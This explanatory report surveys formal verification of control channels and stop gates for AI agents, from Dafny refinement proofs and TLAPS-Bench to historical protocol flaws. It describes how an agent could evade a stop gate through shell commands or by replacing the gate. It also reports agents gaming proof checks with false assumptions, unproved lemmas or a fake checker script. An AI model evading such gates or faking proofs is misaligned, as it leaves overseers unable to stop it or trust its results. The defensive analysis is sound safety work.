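- Step simulation: suppose $(s_M, s_I) \in \mathcal{R}$ and the detailed model can take a step $s_I \xrightarrow{a/e_I} s_I'$. Then the simple model can take a step $s_M \xrightarrow{a/e_M} s_M'$ on the same action, with $(s_M', s_I') \in \mathcal{R}$ and $(e_M, e_I) \in \mathcal{Q}$.
- Preserved safety: for any two steps matched in this way, $\Pi_M(s_M, a, e_M, s_M')$ implies $\Pi_I(s_I, a, e_I, s_I')$.

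The conclusion is that every step of $I$ satisfies $\Pi_I$, whatever chooses the actions.

The proof starts with any run of the detailed model, whose starting state has a partner in the simple model. By step simulation, the first step of the run has a matching step in the simple model, and the two steps end in states that are again partners. Repeating this for each later step builds a run of the simple model with the same actions. The simple model is safe for every sequence of actions, so every step of this run satisfies $\Pi_M$. By preserved safety, every step of the original run then satisfies $\Pi_I$.

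The argument does not depend on how the AI model picks its actions, because the assumption about $M$ covers every sequence of actions. Moon and Varshney conclude that the guarantee does not weaken as AI models improve. That is correct for effects that pass through the interface, but a more capable model may be better at finding effects that bypass it.

Applying the theorem to a running system also requires that everything the agent can do to the outside world go through the interface and appear in the model as a boundary event. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity. Dafny cannot check it, so engineers have to ensure it.

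### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building AI agents. PocketFlow runs an agent as a graph of steps, in which the label that one step returns determines the next. The verified version has four types of action, and the proof establishes three properties for every sequence of them:

- The agent reads only files whose path starts with the path of its workspace folder.
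- It calls only tools on an allowed list.
- It takes no more than a set number of steps.

AI models did most of the writing in an automated pipeline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification and the proof, revising the proof when Dafny rejected it. Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two agents, one that reads files and one that searches documents. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent's graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

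An AI that can see a program may write a specification that only restates what the program does, which would make the proof worthless. Moon and Varshney therefore ran the pipeline twice on each agent, once with the program hidden from the AI while it wrote the safety property and once with the program visible. The runs with the program visible used 25% to 56% more tokens.

Before the final proof, each specification also had to pass three checks: it had to be well-formed, the proof had to fail when the pipeline removed nearly all of the invariant, and the proof had to fail when an AI inserted a plausible mistake. The last two checks resemble OpenClaw's deliberately broken models.

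All three checks missed a serious fault. The document-search agent keeps a list of the documents it has read, each of which should be on an allowed list. The template for the safety property had a place for tool calls but not for documents. The AI that could not see the program used the tool-call list to represent the documents, so the property still restricted them. The AI that could see the program recognised that reading a document is not a tool call, and left the tool-call list empty. "Every tool call is on the allowed list" was then true because the list was empty, and Dafny accepted the proof even though nothing restricted the documents.

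A statement like this is vacuously true, meaning that it is true only because it applies to nothing. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list in a safety property is non-empty in at least one reachable state.

The property about files may also have a gap. The published lemma tests each path with a function named `StartsWith`. If the function only compares characters, as its name suggests, then a workspace of `/work` would allow `/work/../private/keys`, even though `..` leads out of the folder. The software would have to resolve such paths before the test.

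### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that is unproved but must be correct for a proof to apply to the running system. Moon and Varshney list the parts of their system's trusted base. The failures below are invented examples involving the agent that moves customer records.

| Part of the trusted base | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The policy | It forbids deleting a table but allows overwriting it with an empty one |
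| The relations between the simple and detailed models | An event labelled "read" stands for a request that also changes the data |
| Effect exclusivity | The agent finds the database password in a file and connects directly |
| The parser and the code that connects it to the verified program | A strangely formatted reply makes the parser execute part of the text |
| Dafny's proof checker and compiler | A bug makes Dafny accept a false proof |

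The method's main attraction is that the AI model is not on the list. The theorem also doesn't cover Python, the operating system or the hardware, although a fault in any of them could let an effect bypass the gate. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let a program gain privileges it should not have and went unnoticed for nearly a decade, until April 2026. They recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage if one of these unverified layers fails.

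Dafny generated the Python code that runs, but the proof covers a mathematical model that leaves out timing and simultaneous events. Moon and Varshney tested the Python code with both permitted and forbidden actions, and the code recorded only permitted events.

### A gate that stops

None of PocketFlow's three properties concerns stopping. The gate below is an example written for this report, not a published system, and is about as small as an enforcement point can be. It receives actions from the AI model and stop messages from the overseer. It has two modes, RUNNING and STOPPED, and starts in RUNNING. It carries out an action only if the mode is RUNNING and the action is on its list of allowed actions.

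| Mode | Input | Effect | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUNNING | Allowed action | The action | RUNNING |
| RUNNING | Any other action | None | RUNNING |
| RUNNING | Stop | None | STOPPED |
| STOPPED | Allowed action | None | STOPPED |
| STOPPED | Any other action | None | STOPPED |
| STOPPED | Stop | None | STOPPED |

The claim is that no effect follows the switch to STOPPED. After the switch, the next input is an allowed action, another action or a stop. In each of these cases the gate produces no effect and remains in STOPPED. The same cases therefore apply to the input after that, and by induction to every later one. As a policy, the claim is

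$$m = \text{STOPPED} \;\Rightarrow\; e = \text{none} \,\text{ and }\, m' = \text{STOPPED},$$

where $m$ and $m'$ are the modes before and after a step. The proof allows the AI model to send any actions in any order, a million times if it likes.

The unconstrained-model assumption helps find mistakes in a design like this. Suppose the designer adds a "resume" action to the AI model's own interface. The proof would then fail because the model could send "resume" immediately after a stop, even if no real model had ever done so. "Resume" has to come from the overseer instead, and the claim becomes that no effect occurs between a stop and the next "resume".

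Refinement can show whether the extra detail in a real program causes it to violate the policy. For example, a programmer might add a queue, so that the program checks the mode and the list when an action arrives, puts the action in the queue, and carries it out a moment later. To attempt the proof, we pair each state of this program with the state of the simple gate that has the same mode. The starting states match. But if a stop arrives while "delete the old records" is in the queue, the program can delete the records in mode STOPPED. The simple gate has no matching step, so step simulation fails. No other pairing would make the proof work, because the program violates the policy. The programmer can fix this by checking the mode again when the action leaves the queue, and by making that check and the action a single step that a stop cannot interrupt.

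### What the gate's proof leaves open

The theorem applies only after the gate switches to STOPPED and doesn't guarantee that the switch happens. If the line loses every stop message, the gate stays in RUNNING and the theorem is still true. A lease covers this case by making the gate switch on its own when the overseer's permission runs out.

The gate also does not undo what the agent has already done. Records that the agent deleted before the stop stay deleted, and a long job it started on another server may continue while the gate is in STOPPED. To end that job too, an overseer needs a gate that can cancel it and a proof that covers the cancellation.

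Suppose the designer adds "run this shell command" to the allowed actions. A shell command is a line of text that the operating system executes, and it can do nearly anything the agent's account has permission to do. The six rows of the table and the proof stay the same. But while the gate is in RUNNING, the AI model can send a command that starts a separate program, which can delete the records an hour later without going through the gate. Another command might replace the gate with a copy that ignores stops. Effect exclusivity no longer holds, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the real system, even though it is still true of the formal model.

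Moon and Varshney accept this limit and conclude that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the designer makes the interface. An agent that moves customer records could probably manage with a dozen specific actions. But a programming agent has to run code it has just written, so its interface needs something close to a shell, and its overseer must rely mainly on the sandbox.

### How AI came to write the proofs

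Proofs about real software used to take specialists years. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* counts seL4, a fully verified operating-system kernel, among the field's successes, but describes such work as highly labour-intensive and hard to scale. Microsoft's *Project Everest* gives figures for EverCrypt, a cryptographic library that people wrote in F*, a programming language designed for proofs.

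According to F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, AI agents have been able to write proofs on this scale since late 2025. In Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), a researcher describes directing agents that formalised much of a standard algorithms textbook. The researcher gave instructions only in ordinary English and wrote no specifications, code or proofs. The agents' largest result is a client and server for TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic and would probably carry a control channel's messages. The client and server total nearly 150,000 lines of code and proof, according to F*'s *Stateful Services*.

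| Project | Code and proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| EverCrypt | 107,000 lines | About three person-years |
| About 50 textbook algorithms and data structures | More than 100,000 lines | A few weeks of agents' work, directed mainly by one researcher |
| TLS 1.3 client and server | Nearly 150,000 lines | About two weeks of agents' work, and about $3,000 in tokens |

Line count is a poor measure of a proof, because a shorter proof is usually better. The TLS agents also had a head start, since they reused verified cryptographic routines from Project Everest. Looking back on Everest after almost a decade, Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues describe its goal as verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections, including TLS. But the agents also completed the proof of the main handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a connection. Everest never finished that proof, according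 to F*'s *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server*.

The agents' version covers one common configuration of TLS. It works with OpenSSL, a widely used implementation, as either client or server. Its developers do not consider it ready for production. The proofs show that the programs follow the specification, and that a client and server that agree on the handshake messages also agree on the encryption keys. They do not cover cryptographic security, so they do not rule out an attacker forging an "approve" message on a control channel.

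### Harder targets and attempts to cheat

Most protocols are less well documented than TLS, and someone has to discover the invariants their proofs depend on. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on this task. Each agent gets a TLA+ specification and a property, and must find the invariants and write a proof that the TLA+ proof checker accepts.

Cheng and colleagues tested only OpenAI's models. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, proving 31 of 70 properties (44.3%) in at least one of three attempts, for about $329 in total. GPT-6 Astra proved 30. The researchers had removed the tasks that AI agents found easy, so these scores understate what the agents could do with a typical protocol. Both Sol and Astra proved all 15 properties, including liveness properties, of FLASH, a protocol that keeps copies of a computer's memory consistent.

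The agents struggled mostly with invariants. One task required a proof that ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, has at most one active leader in each period. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines and failed. Astra succeeded with a compact invariant that counts both recorded votes and acknowledgements still in transit as support for a leader. Like the alternating-bit invariant, it covers messages that have not yet arrived.

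Elementary errors have become rare. In *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation*, Zhou and Tripakis (2025) found that models such as OpenAI's o3-mini often wrote TLA+ proofs with syntax errors, even after receiving the checker's error messages. Such errors account for only 31 of the 2,068 failed attempts that Cheng and colleagues classified.

Some agents tried to cheat. One added an assumption equivalent to "false is true", from which any statement follows. Another used a lemma without proving it. A third replaced the proof checker with a short script that printed "All 214 obligations proved". Cheng and colleagues prevent this by making the specification read-only, tracing every lemma a proof depends on, and checking the result on a system the agent has never touched. Anyone who lets an AI agent write the proof for a gate that will later restrain AI agents needs the same precautions.

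### Why the specification becomes the scarce part

A proof checker saves people from reading the proof, but they still have to read the statement being proved. The F* developers illustrate this with a small calculator service whose specification is a few dozen lines long. An agent wrote about 4,500 lines of code and proof to go with it, which nobody has to read because F* has checked that the program follows the specification. The TLS specification is a few thousand lines long, compared with more than 130,000 lines for the rest of the project. Agents wrote that specification too, working from the published standard, and reading it carefully is a substantial job.

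Specifications often contain errors even after experts have examined them. While preparing their tasks, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in specifications, many of which had already been through extensive model checking. A specification for the MongoDB database wrongly allowed one transaction to use two routers that disagreed about the time at which to read the data. Model checking had missed this error because the model had only one router.

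Proving further facts about a specification can reveal whether it means what its writers intended, which was the purpose of the TLS proof about matching keys. The F* developers also relied on their tests with OpenSSL, since a misreading of the standard would probably have stopped the two programs from connecting. A company's private rules for its own agent have no independent implementation to test against, so someone who knows which records matter has to read the rules and notice, for example, that overwriting a table can be as bad as deleting it. AI agents can now write proofs faster than people can review the rules in this way.

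The stop gate is a favourable case. Its policy forbids everything, so it fits on one line and nobody has to define which effects are harmful.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for extending formal guarantees from software to the world it acts on. Ammann, a co-author, summarises the framework as having three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI's outputs against both before they take effect. Testing covers only some of the situations an AI will face, and the framework's supporters want powerful systems to meet standards closer to those for aircraft and nuclear plants.

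Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This guaranteed against bugs in the code, but not against a failed landing or a defective transistor in the computer. He cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

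The most disputed example is a DNA-making machine that comes with a proof that it cannot produce anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person requires simulating the whole body, with its 36 trillion cells, over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

Ammann replies that a model of the world can support a guarantee without being exact, as long as its errors are on the cautious side. For example, a model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees is enough to prove that the temperature never reaches 60. Similarly, one could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating the illness. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.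 Martinez Suñe adds that the framework does not require a failure rate of zero, because the safety specification can itself be a limit on the probability of harm.

Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the framework, gives a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's essay. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the machine would make only those. Like the stop gate, the machine would then only have to check whether an action is on a list. Proving that it does so correctly is well within reach, but the board would have to judge correctly, without a proof, which sequences are safe to permit.

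Defining harm is difficult even when everything involved is software. A commenter in the discussion of Dickson's essay accepts that one could prove a program never runs two motors against each other, but argues that no known method could prove it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The proof would need a description of everything that could go wrong elsewhere. This objection applies to the gate in RUNNING, because an allowed action may do damage that nobody foresaw, but not in STOPPED, when there are no requests.

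Dickson also points out that a person who receives a proof about a machine can't easily tell whether the machine in use is the one in the proof. A remote overseer of a control channel has this problem, since a server that is supposed to run the verified gate could be running something else. Dickson expects that guaranteeing a match would require continuous physical inspection. In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro puts more hope in hardware designed from the start so that people can verify its safety.

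The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Dickson wants engineers to keep verifying the code of powerful AI systems. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also favours verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. Ammann does not claim that the framework solves the whole problem. She considers it unsuitable for chatbots and better suited to systems that science already describes well, such as power grids and supply chains. They still disagree, mainly about how much cautious models of the physical world can achieve, and nobody has yet settled the question with a convincing demonstration. The answer matters much less for a stop gate in front of a database than for a robot or a DNA machine.

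Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had dropped a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

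ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the programme as it stood in mid-2026, with Ammann as director and Dalrymple as an adviser. By then the programme had cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, but the shift also brings the programme closer to problems where its critics expect proofs to work. In a funding call open until 1 July 2026, ARIA asked how ambitious a security-critical system people can verify today. The call had two tracks, one for teams that build and verify such systems and one for adversarial evaluation.

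## How verified and certified protocols have fared in use

Huggins's proof assumes that both ends of a transfer follow Kermit's rules. Other verified protocols relied on assumptions that seemed just as natural, but some were false. In the best-documented cases, the problems came mainly from a participant, a step or a piece of software that the proof left out.

### A dishonest participant in the Needham-Schroeder protocol

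In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with Alice's public key but only Alice can decrypt it. Apart from the steps that fetch the public keys, the protocol has three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number, encrypted for Bob.
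2. Bob returns Alice's number with a new one of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

A nonce is a number that someone generates for a single use. Only Bob could have decrypted Alice's nonce, so its return seems to prove that she is talking to Bob. By the same reasoning, Bob seems to have proof that he is talking to Alice.

*A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1990) turned reasoning of this kind into formal rules about what each participant is entitled to believe. Suppose an enforcement point shares a secret key only with the overseer and receives "stop" encrypted with that key. One rule lets it conclude that the overseer once said "stop". A second rule lets it conclude that the overseer still means it, but only if something in the message shows that the message is recent. Otherwise, it could be a copy of last week's order.

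Burrows and colleagues used the logic to find mistakes. A draft of the X.509 security standard suggested that recipients could skip checking a timestamp in one protocol. They showed that a recipient who skipped the check could establish only that the sender had said something at some point, possibly long ago. They also found that each side in the Needham-Schroeder protocol has to assume that the message delivering the other's public key is recent. Under that assumption, they derived the intended conclusion that each side shares secret numbers with the other.

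"A Logic of Authentication" states that its method allows for hostile intruders but makes "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", where a principal is a participant in the protocol.

Lowe dropped this restriction in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*. In his model, the intruder is also a legitimate user with a valid key, so Alice may choose to open a session with the intruder. FDR is a program that checks whether a specification permits every run of a model. The specification was that Bob completes a session with Alice only if Alice has been running the protocol with Bob. FDR found a violation in which Alice opens a session with the intruder, who uses it to impersonate her in a session with Bob. The flaw, which Lowe first reported in 1995, had gone unnoticed for 17 years.

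The second message is the weak point because its encrypted part does not name Bob, so Alice cannot tell which of her sessions it belongs to. Lowe's repair adds Bob's name.

Burrows and colleagues translated each message into a formula before analysing it. They translated this one into a formula in which Bob's number is a secret shared by Alice and Bob, so the formula contains the name that the real message lacks. They considered such meanings implicit because an honest participant would not otherwise send the message. Lowe describes an earlier published proof of the protocol as incorrect, apparently meaning theirs. That seems a little harsh given the exclusion they stated, but anyone who relied on the result without reading the exclusion would have been just as exposed to attack.

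FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in a small system with one initiator and one responder, each taking part in a single session. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one, so the result holds for larger systems too. His proof assumed perfect encryption. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) removed that assumption and proved the repaired protocol secure against active attacks when it uses standard encryption methods that have their own security proofs.

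An overseer with several agents faces a similar risk, because each agent may hold valid credentials and one may misbehave. An "approve" message should therefore name the agent, the action and the request it answers, all within its encrypted part. Otherwise one agent might be able to present an approval meant for another.

### The Wi-Fi handshake and the installation of keys

The WPA2 security protocol protected most Wi-Fi traffic in the 2010s. When a laptop joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake, from which both derive a temporary encryption key. Each then installs the key, meaning it starts using the key to encrypt traffic. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gives a proof that covers this handshake and reports that the proof holds for a variety of ways of recovering from failures.

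In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could defeat the protection without learning the password. The encryption combines the key with a counter that increases with every message, and it is secure only if no counter value repeats with the same key. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) notes that the security proofs for the encryption methods state this condition. Installing a key sets its counter to zero. Like Kermit, the handshake resends a message when the reply goes missing, and a device that received the repeat would install the same key again, which reset the counter and broke the condition.

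None of this contradicts what He and colleagues proved. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the temporary key stays private and both sides still confirm each other's identity, but the proof does not model when a device should install the key. The handshake and the encryption each had a proof, and the fault lay in how the two were combined.

Kermit discards repeated packets, and a control channel likewise needs to ensure that a repeated message changes nothing, including the channel's own records. If a repeated "approve" reset the enforcement point's list of used approvals, old approvals would become valid again.

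*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 analysis, any one of which would have hidden the problem.

| Simplification | What it left out |
|---|---|
| No model of the encryption layer | The harm from repeating a counter value |
| Only one of the protocol's counters, with an invariant that it always increases | Devices that follow the standard and still reset a counter |
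| Each protocol as a straight line of steps | Repeats and other transitions that lead to a reset |

The proof in the second row stood only for the model. Its invariant did not hold for devices that complied with the standard.

Repairing the protocol took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens argued informally for one set of countermeasures, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both sets and proposed further countermeasures.

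Cremers and colleagues then built a model with the missing details, including repeated messages, key renewals and a power-saving sleep mode, and analysed it with the automated prover Tamarin. They made the worst-case assumption that an attacker learns the encryption key as soon as a counter value repeats. Without the patches, the model reproduced the attacks. With two of the patches, they proved that the keys stay secret and that each completed handshake corresponds to exactly one on the other side. The first patch forbids a device to reset the counter of a key it is already using, and the second makes the device delete the key for group messages before it goes to sleep.

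The analysis has about 70 lemmas, and Tamarin proved nearly all of them without help in about two hours. Almost all of that time was spent on two lemmas stating that neither side repeats a counter value, which was the hardest part of the problem and one the earlier analysis had left out.

Even the new proof covers only the design. Some Wi-Fi chips had a flaw called Kr00k that made them keep sending data after a device had disconnected. The standard did not call for this behaviour, so the proof remains valid, but it did not protect the owners of those chips. Cremers and colleagues also did not establish whether an attacker could still make a device reinstall an old group key, which might allow the attacker to replay group messages.

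They contrast WPA2 with TLS 1.3, whose design they consider relatively easy to analyse. Researchers began analysing TLS 1.3 before its design was final, and Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi published verified models of the candidate standard in 2017, a year before the final version. Changing a draft is much easier than patching millions of routers, and the designers of a new control channel can still have their design analysed before it is final.

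### Abstract state machines and the next Wi-Fi standard

WPA3, the successor to WPA2, has a new handshake. The standard describes it twice, as an exchange between two parties and as a state machine inside one device. In *What a Mesh*, Metere, Lilli and colleagues (2026) modelled both. For the second, they used abstract state machines, the notation Huggins used for the Kermit proof, with software that can run the models and pass them to a model checker.

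The researchers needed two models because neither tool covers everything. They modelled the exchange in ProVerif, which allows for an attacker who controls the whole network. ProVerif could not handle a counter in one of the messages, so they replaced the counter with a random number. It is also unsuited to finding deadlocks. The abstract state machines include counters, queues and retries but no attacker, so the researchers had to judge by hand whether anyone could exploit the faults they found there.

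One fault was discovered when a test scenario failed. The standard has a supervising process that reacts to an event called "Sync", but nothing in the device produces that event. Sync is a counter, and the process should have reacted when the counter exceeded its limit. A human reader would probably have guessed the intended meaning, and a programmer might have guessed it differently, but an executable model needs the condition stated explicitly.

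Metere and colleagues found more than 20 previously undocumented problems in a version of the standard that already included fixes for earlier attacks. Not all of these problems lead to practical attacks. The IEEE working group accepted 19 of the 25 corrections they proposed. It agreed that the other six addressed real issues but considered those issues too unlikely to justify a change. Because a standards body also has to consider cost and compatibility, it may leave unfixed a rare failure that would still invalidate a proof.

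Like the older work, their analysis assumes that both devices are honest and follow the state machine correctly, so it would not reveal a problem of the kind Lowe found.

### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

The Wi-Fi proofs concern designs, but Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs whose code had machine-checked proofs. Each program runs on a group of servers that keep copies of the same data, and the copies have to stay consistent when messages get lost or servers crash. IronFleet and Verdi make the group behave like one reliable server. Chapar gives a weaker guarantee, that nobody sees a change without being able to see the earlier changes it depends on.

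The researchers read the code and documentation, wrote down what each system seemed to assume, and tested whether those assumptions were true. They built a tool that duplicates and reorders network packets, interrupts writes to disk and produces false system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also checked for bugs known from unverified systems. They reported the problems to the developers, who confirmed them but did not consider one of them a bug. Searching for faults in the protocols alone took more than eight months.

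| Where the bugs were | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Code joining verified and unverified parts | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Proved protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The joining code passes messages between the verified program and the network or disk. Several of its bugs involve problems familiar from work on Kermit. Chapar's protocol assumes a reliable network, but the joining code used a transmission method that can lose and duplicate packets. The server never resent a lost update, and it applied a duplicated one twice, which could overwrite newer data. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not mark the ones inside a client's data, so the server could mistake part of the data for another command. Kermit's `#` encoding prevents this confusion.

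Another of Verdi's bugs occurred when a server restarted after a crash and tried to open its saved data. If the operating system returned a temporary error, such as too many open files, the server continued as if no saved data existed. An enforcement point that stores a record of stop orders could lose track of them in the same way, which is another reason for it to start up with the agent stopped.

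Nine of the 11 bugs in the joining code could make a server crash or hang. One of these crashes occurred in code generated from a proved function, which ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use. In a control channel, a crash of the enforcement point stops the agent if every action has to pass through that point. If the enforcement point can only interrupt an agent that acts directly, a crash leaves the agent running with no way to stop it.

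The specification bugs had no effect on the running servers, but they made the proofs weaker than they appeared. IronFleet's code carried out each request only once, as users would expect, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behavior by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include this behavior. In Chapar, a test program checked a condition immediately after an "if" statement that had already established it, so the check could never fail.

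The worst of the tool bugs let any program pass, including one that asserted "false". IronFleet's build tool ran the Dafny verifier and read its output, but stopped after a line reporting no errors, so it missed the next line, which could report that the prover had crashed. The core of the verifier, which reasons about proofs, was not known to be involved. The developers fixed the bug, but Moon and Varshney's containment proof also depends on Dafny, and a team that relies on such a proof can easily check that its tools still reject a false statement.

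Chapar's developers answered that their guarantee holds as long as the network behaves as the proof assumes, and suggested using acknowledgements and limits on message size to ensure that it does. Fonseca and colleagues took a similar view and wrote tests for the joining code, the specifications and the tools, which detect 13 of the 16 bugs. These parts are usually only a few hundred lines long, so testing them thoroughly is realistic.

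The lack of bugs found in the proved protocols is good evidence for verification, though it is hard to say how strong. Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system's protocol. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since a verified part can violate its proved properties only if the programmer makes a mistake and a fault in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it.

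They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger, have many more users and were searched differently. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, also argues that a fair test would compare verification with other ways of finding faults, given the same resources. Eight months of searching in three verified protocols found no faults, but nobody knows what the same effort spent on ordinary testing would have achieved.

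### Why these cases give no failure rate

The histories of Needham-Schroeder and WPA2 don't provide a failure rate, because they include the failures but not the number of systems or hours of use to divide by. People wrote about these protocols because they failed, and nobody has a reason to write a paper about a verified protocol that works for 30 years without trouble.

Undiscovered flaws distort the count in the other direction, because a flawed protocol counts as a success until someone finds the flaw. A survey in 1994 would have listed Needham-Schroeder as a success, and WPA2's handshake would have counted as one for 12 years after its proof appeared.

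Fonseca and colleagues chose their systems before they knew the outcome, which reduces selection bias, but there were only three and all were research prototypes. If the three were a random sample of verified systems and the search missed nothing, the chance of finding no protocol bugs would be $(1-p)^3$, where $p$ is the share of all verified systems that have one. This chance stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 63%, so the result is compatible with anything from no faulty protocols to a majority of them. An earlier study that Fonseca and colleagues cite reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, which has a formal proof.

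*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023) reviews verified systems in practical use and examines how far their results apply to the rest of the software industry. Such a review can show that verification is feasible in many settings, but it cannot provide a failure rate for all attempts because it covers only projects that reached deployment.

A single case proves that a particular assumption can fail and usually shows how, which is more useful to someone designing a control channel than an average over unrelated programs. The cases above suggest testing what happens when a valid participant is dishonest, when a message arrives twice, and when the unverified software between the verified protocol and the network receives unexpected input.

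### Safety channels that assume a faulty network

In factories and on railways, engineers have to meet a numerical failure rate. When someone presses an emergency stop button, the signal may travel over the same network as ordinary data, through uncertified switches and software. The international standard IEC 61784-3 deals with this through the "black channel" principle. The designer assumes that everything between the two endpoints may lose, repeat, delay, reorder, misdirect or damage any message, and puts all the protection into the endpoints.

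| What the endpoints add | Faults it reveals |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | Lost, repeated, inserted or reordered messages |
| Timeout | Messages that arrive late or not at all |
| Identifiers for sender and receiver | Messages from or for another device |
| Check value | Damaged messages |

PROFIsafe, which connects safety devices in factories, works this way, and RaSTA uses similar measures in railway signalling. Kermit has three of the four measures but no identifiers, because its serial line joined only two computers.

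PROFIsafe differs from Kermit mainly in how it responds to a fault. Kermit tries again and, if retries keep failing, reports an error. PROFIsafe works more like a lease that must be renewed. If no valid message arrives before the timeout, the receiving device switches its outputs to preset safe values, which normally stops the machine.

A common target for such functions is safety integrity level 3, which for continuous operation allows fewer than $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour. Designers usually allot 1% of this to communication, which is $10^{-9}$ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years. The limit applies only to dangerous failures, so a machine that stops twice a day for no reason could meet it and still be too unreliable to use.

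A rough calculation shows what check value this target requires. If a device receives 100 messages per second and noise damages one in 1,000, then 360 damaged messages arrive every hour. As with Kermit, the calculation assumes that the damage is thorough enough to make every check value equally likely.

| Check | Damaged messages accepted per hour |
|---|---|
| 6 bits, Kermit's standard check | 5.6 |
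| 16 bits, Kermit's longest check | 0.0055, or about one every eight days |
| 32 bits | $8.4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 40 bits | $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$ |

At this level of noise, even a 32-bit check misses the target by a factor of 84, though it would meet the target on a network that damages only one message in a million. The designer therefore needs a defensible upper limit on the noise, and under the black channel principle cannot simply assume that the network is reliable.

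These figures cover accidents but not forgery, so a control channel that might face an attacker also needs cryptographic authentication. The target also doesn't cover the decision to send the stop, so a channel that delivers every message perfectly can meet it even if the person at the console fails to notice the problem.

### Lost links and safe states

A remotely flown aircraft can't treat silence in quite the same way, because cutting the motors in mid-air may be the most dangerous response. The European Union's product rules for several classes of small drone, in Delegated Regulation 2019/945, require the drone to have a dependable and predictable method of restoring a failed control link, or else of ending the flight in a way that limits harm to other people. Depending on the drone, this might mean hovering, flying back to its starting point or landing.

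Predictability matters because other people have to plan around the aircraft. In the United States, a drone with a transponder can transmit the code 7400 to tell air traffic controllers that it has lost its link. Controllers can then expect the drone to follow the route its operator set in advance, and can keep other aircraft out of its way.

All these systems have endpoints that are much simpler than an AI agent. A safety relay has a few inputs and a short set of rules, so engineers can examine all of its behaviour. Its designers also know the safe state beforehand, and stopping is a physical state that a sensor can confirm, such as a motor without power or a train with its brakes on. The drone is the hardest of the three because its safe state depends on its location, but someone can still work out a procedure before take-off.

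The enforcement point of a control channel can be about as simple as a safety relay. Defining a safe state for the agent's work is harder. For the agent that moves customer records, the team might decide that "stopped" means the current batch is either complete or fully undone, and no job is still running on another server. Software can check both conditions. But an agent that writes and runs its own programs may have started jobs on machines its overseers do not know about, and no sensor detects when the last job has ended.

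## Experiments on language models as one end of the channel

Nobody can write down every state of a language model, as engineers can for a safety relay. The model's size is a real obstacle, but not the main one.

### Ten to the power of 5.3 million inputs

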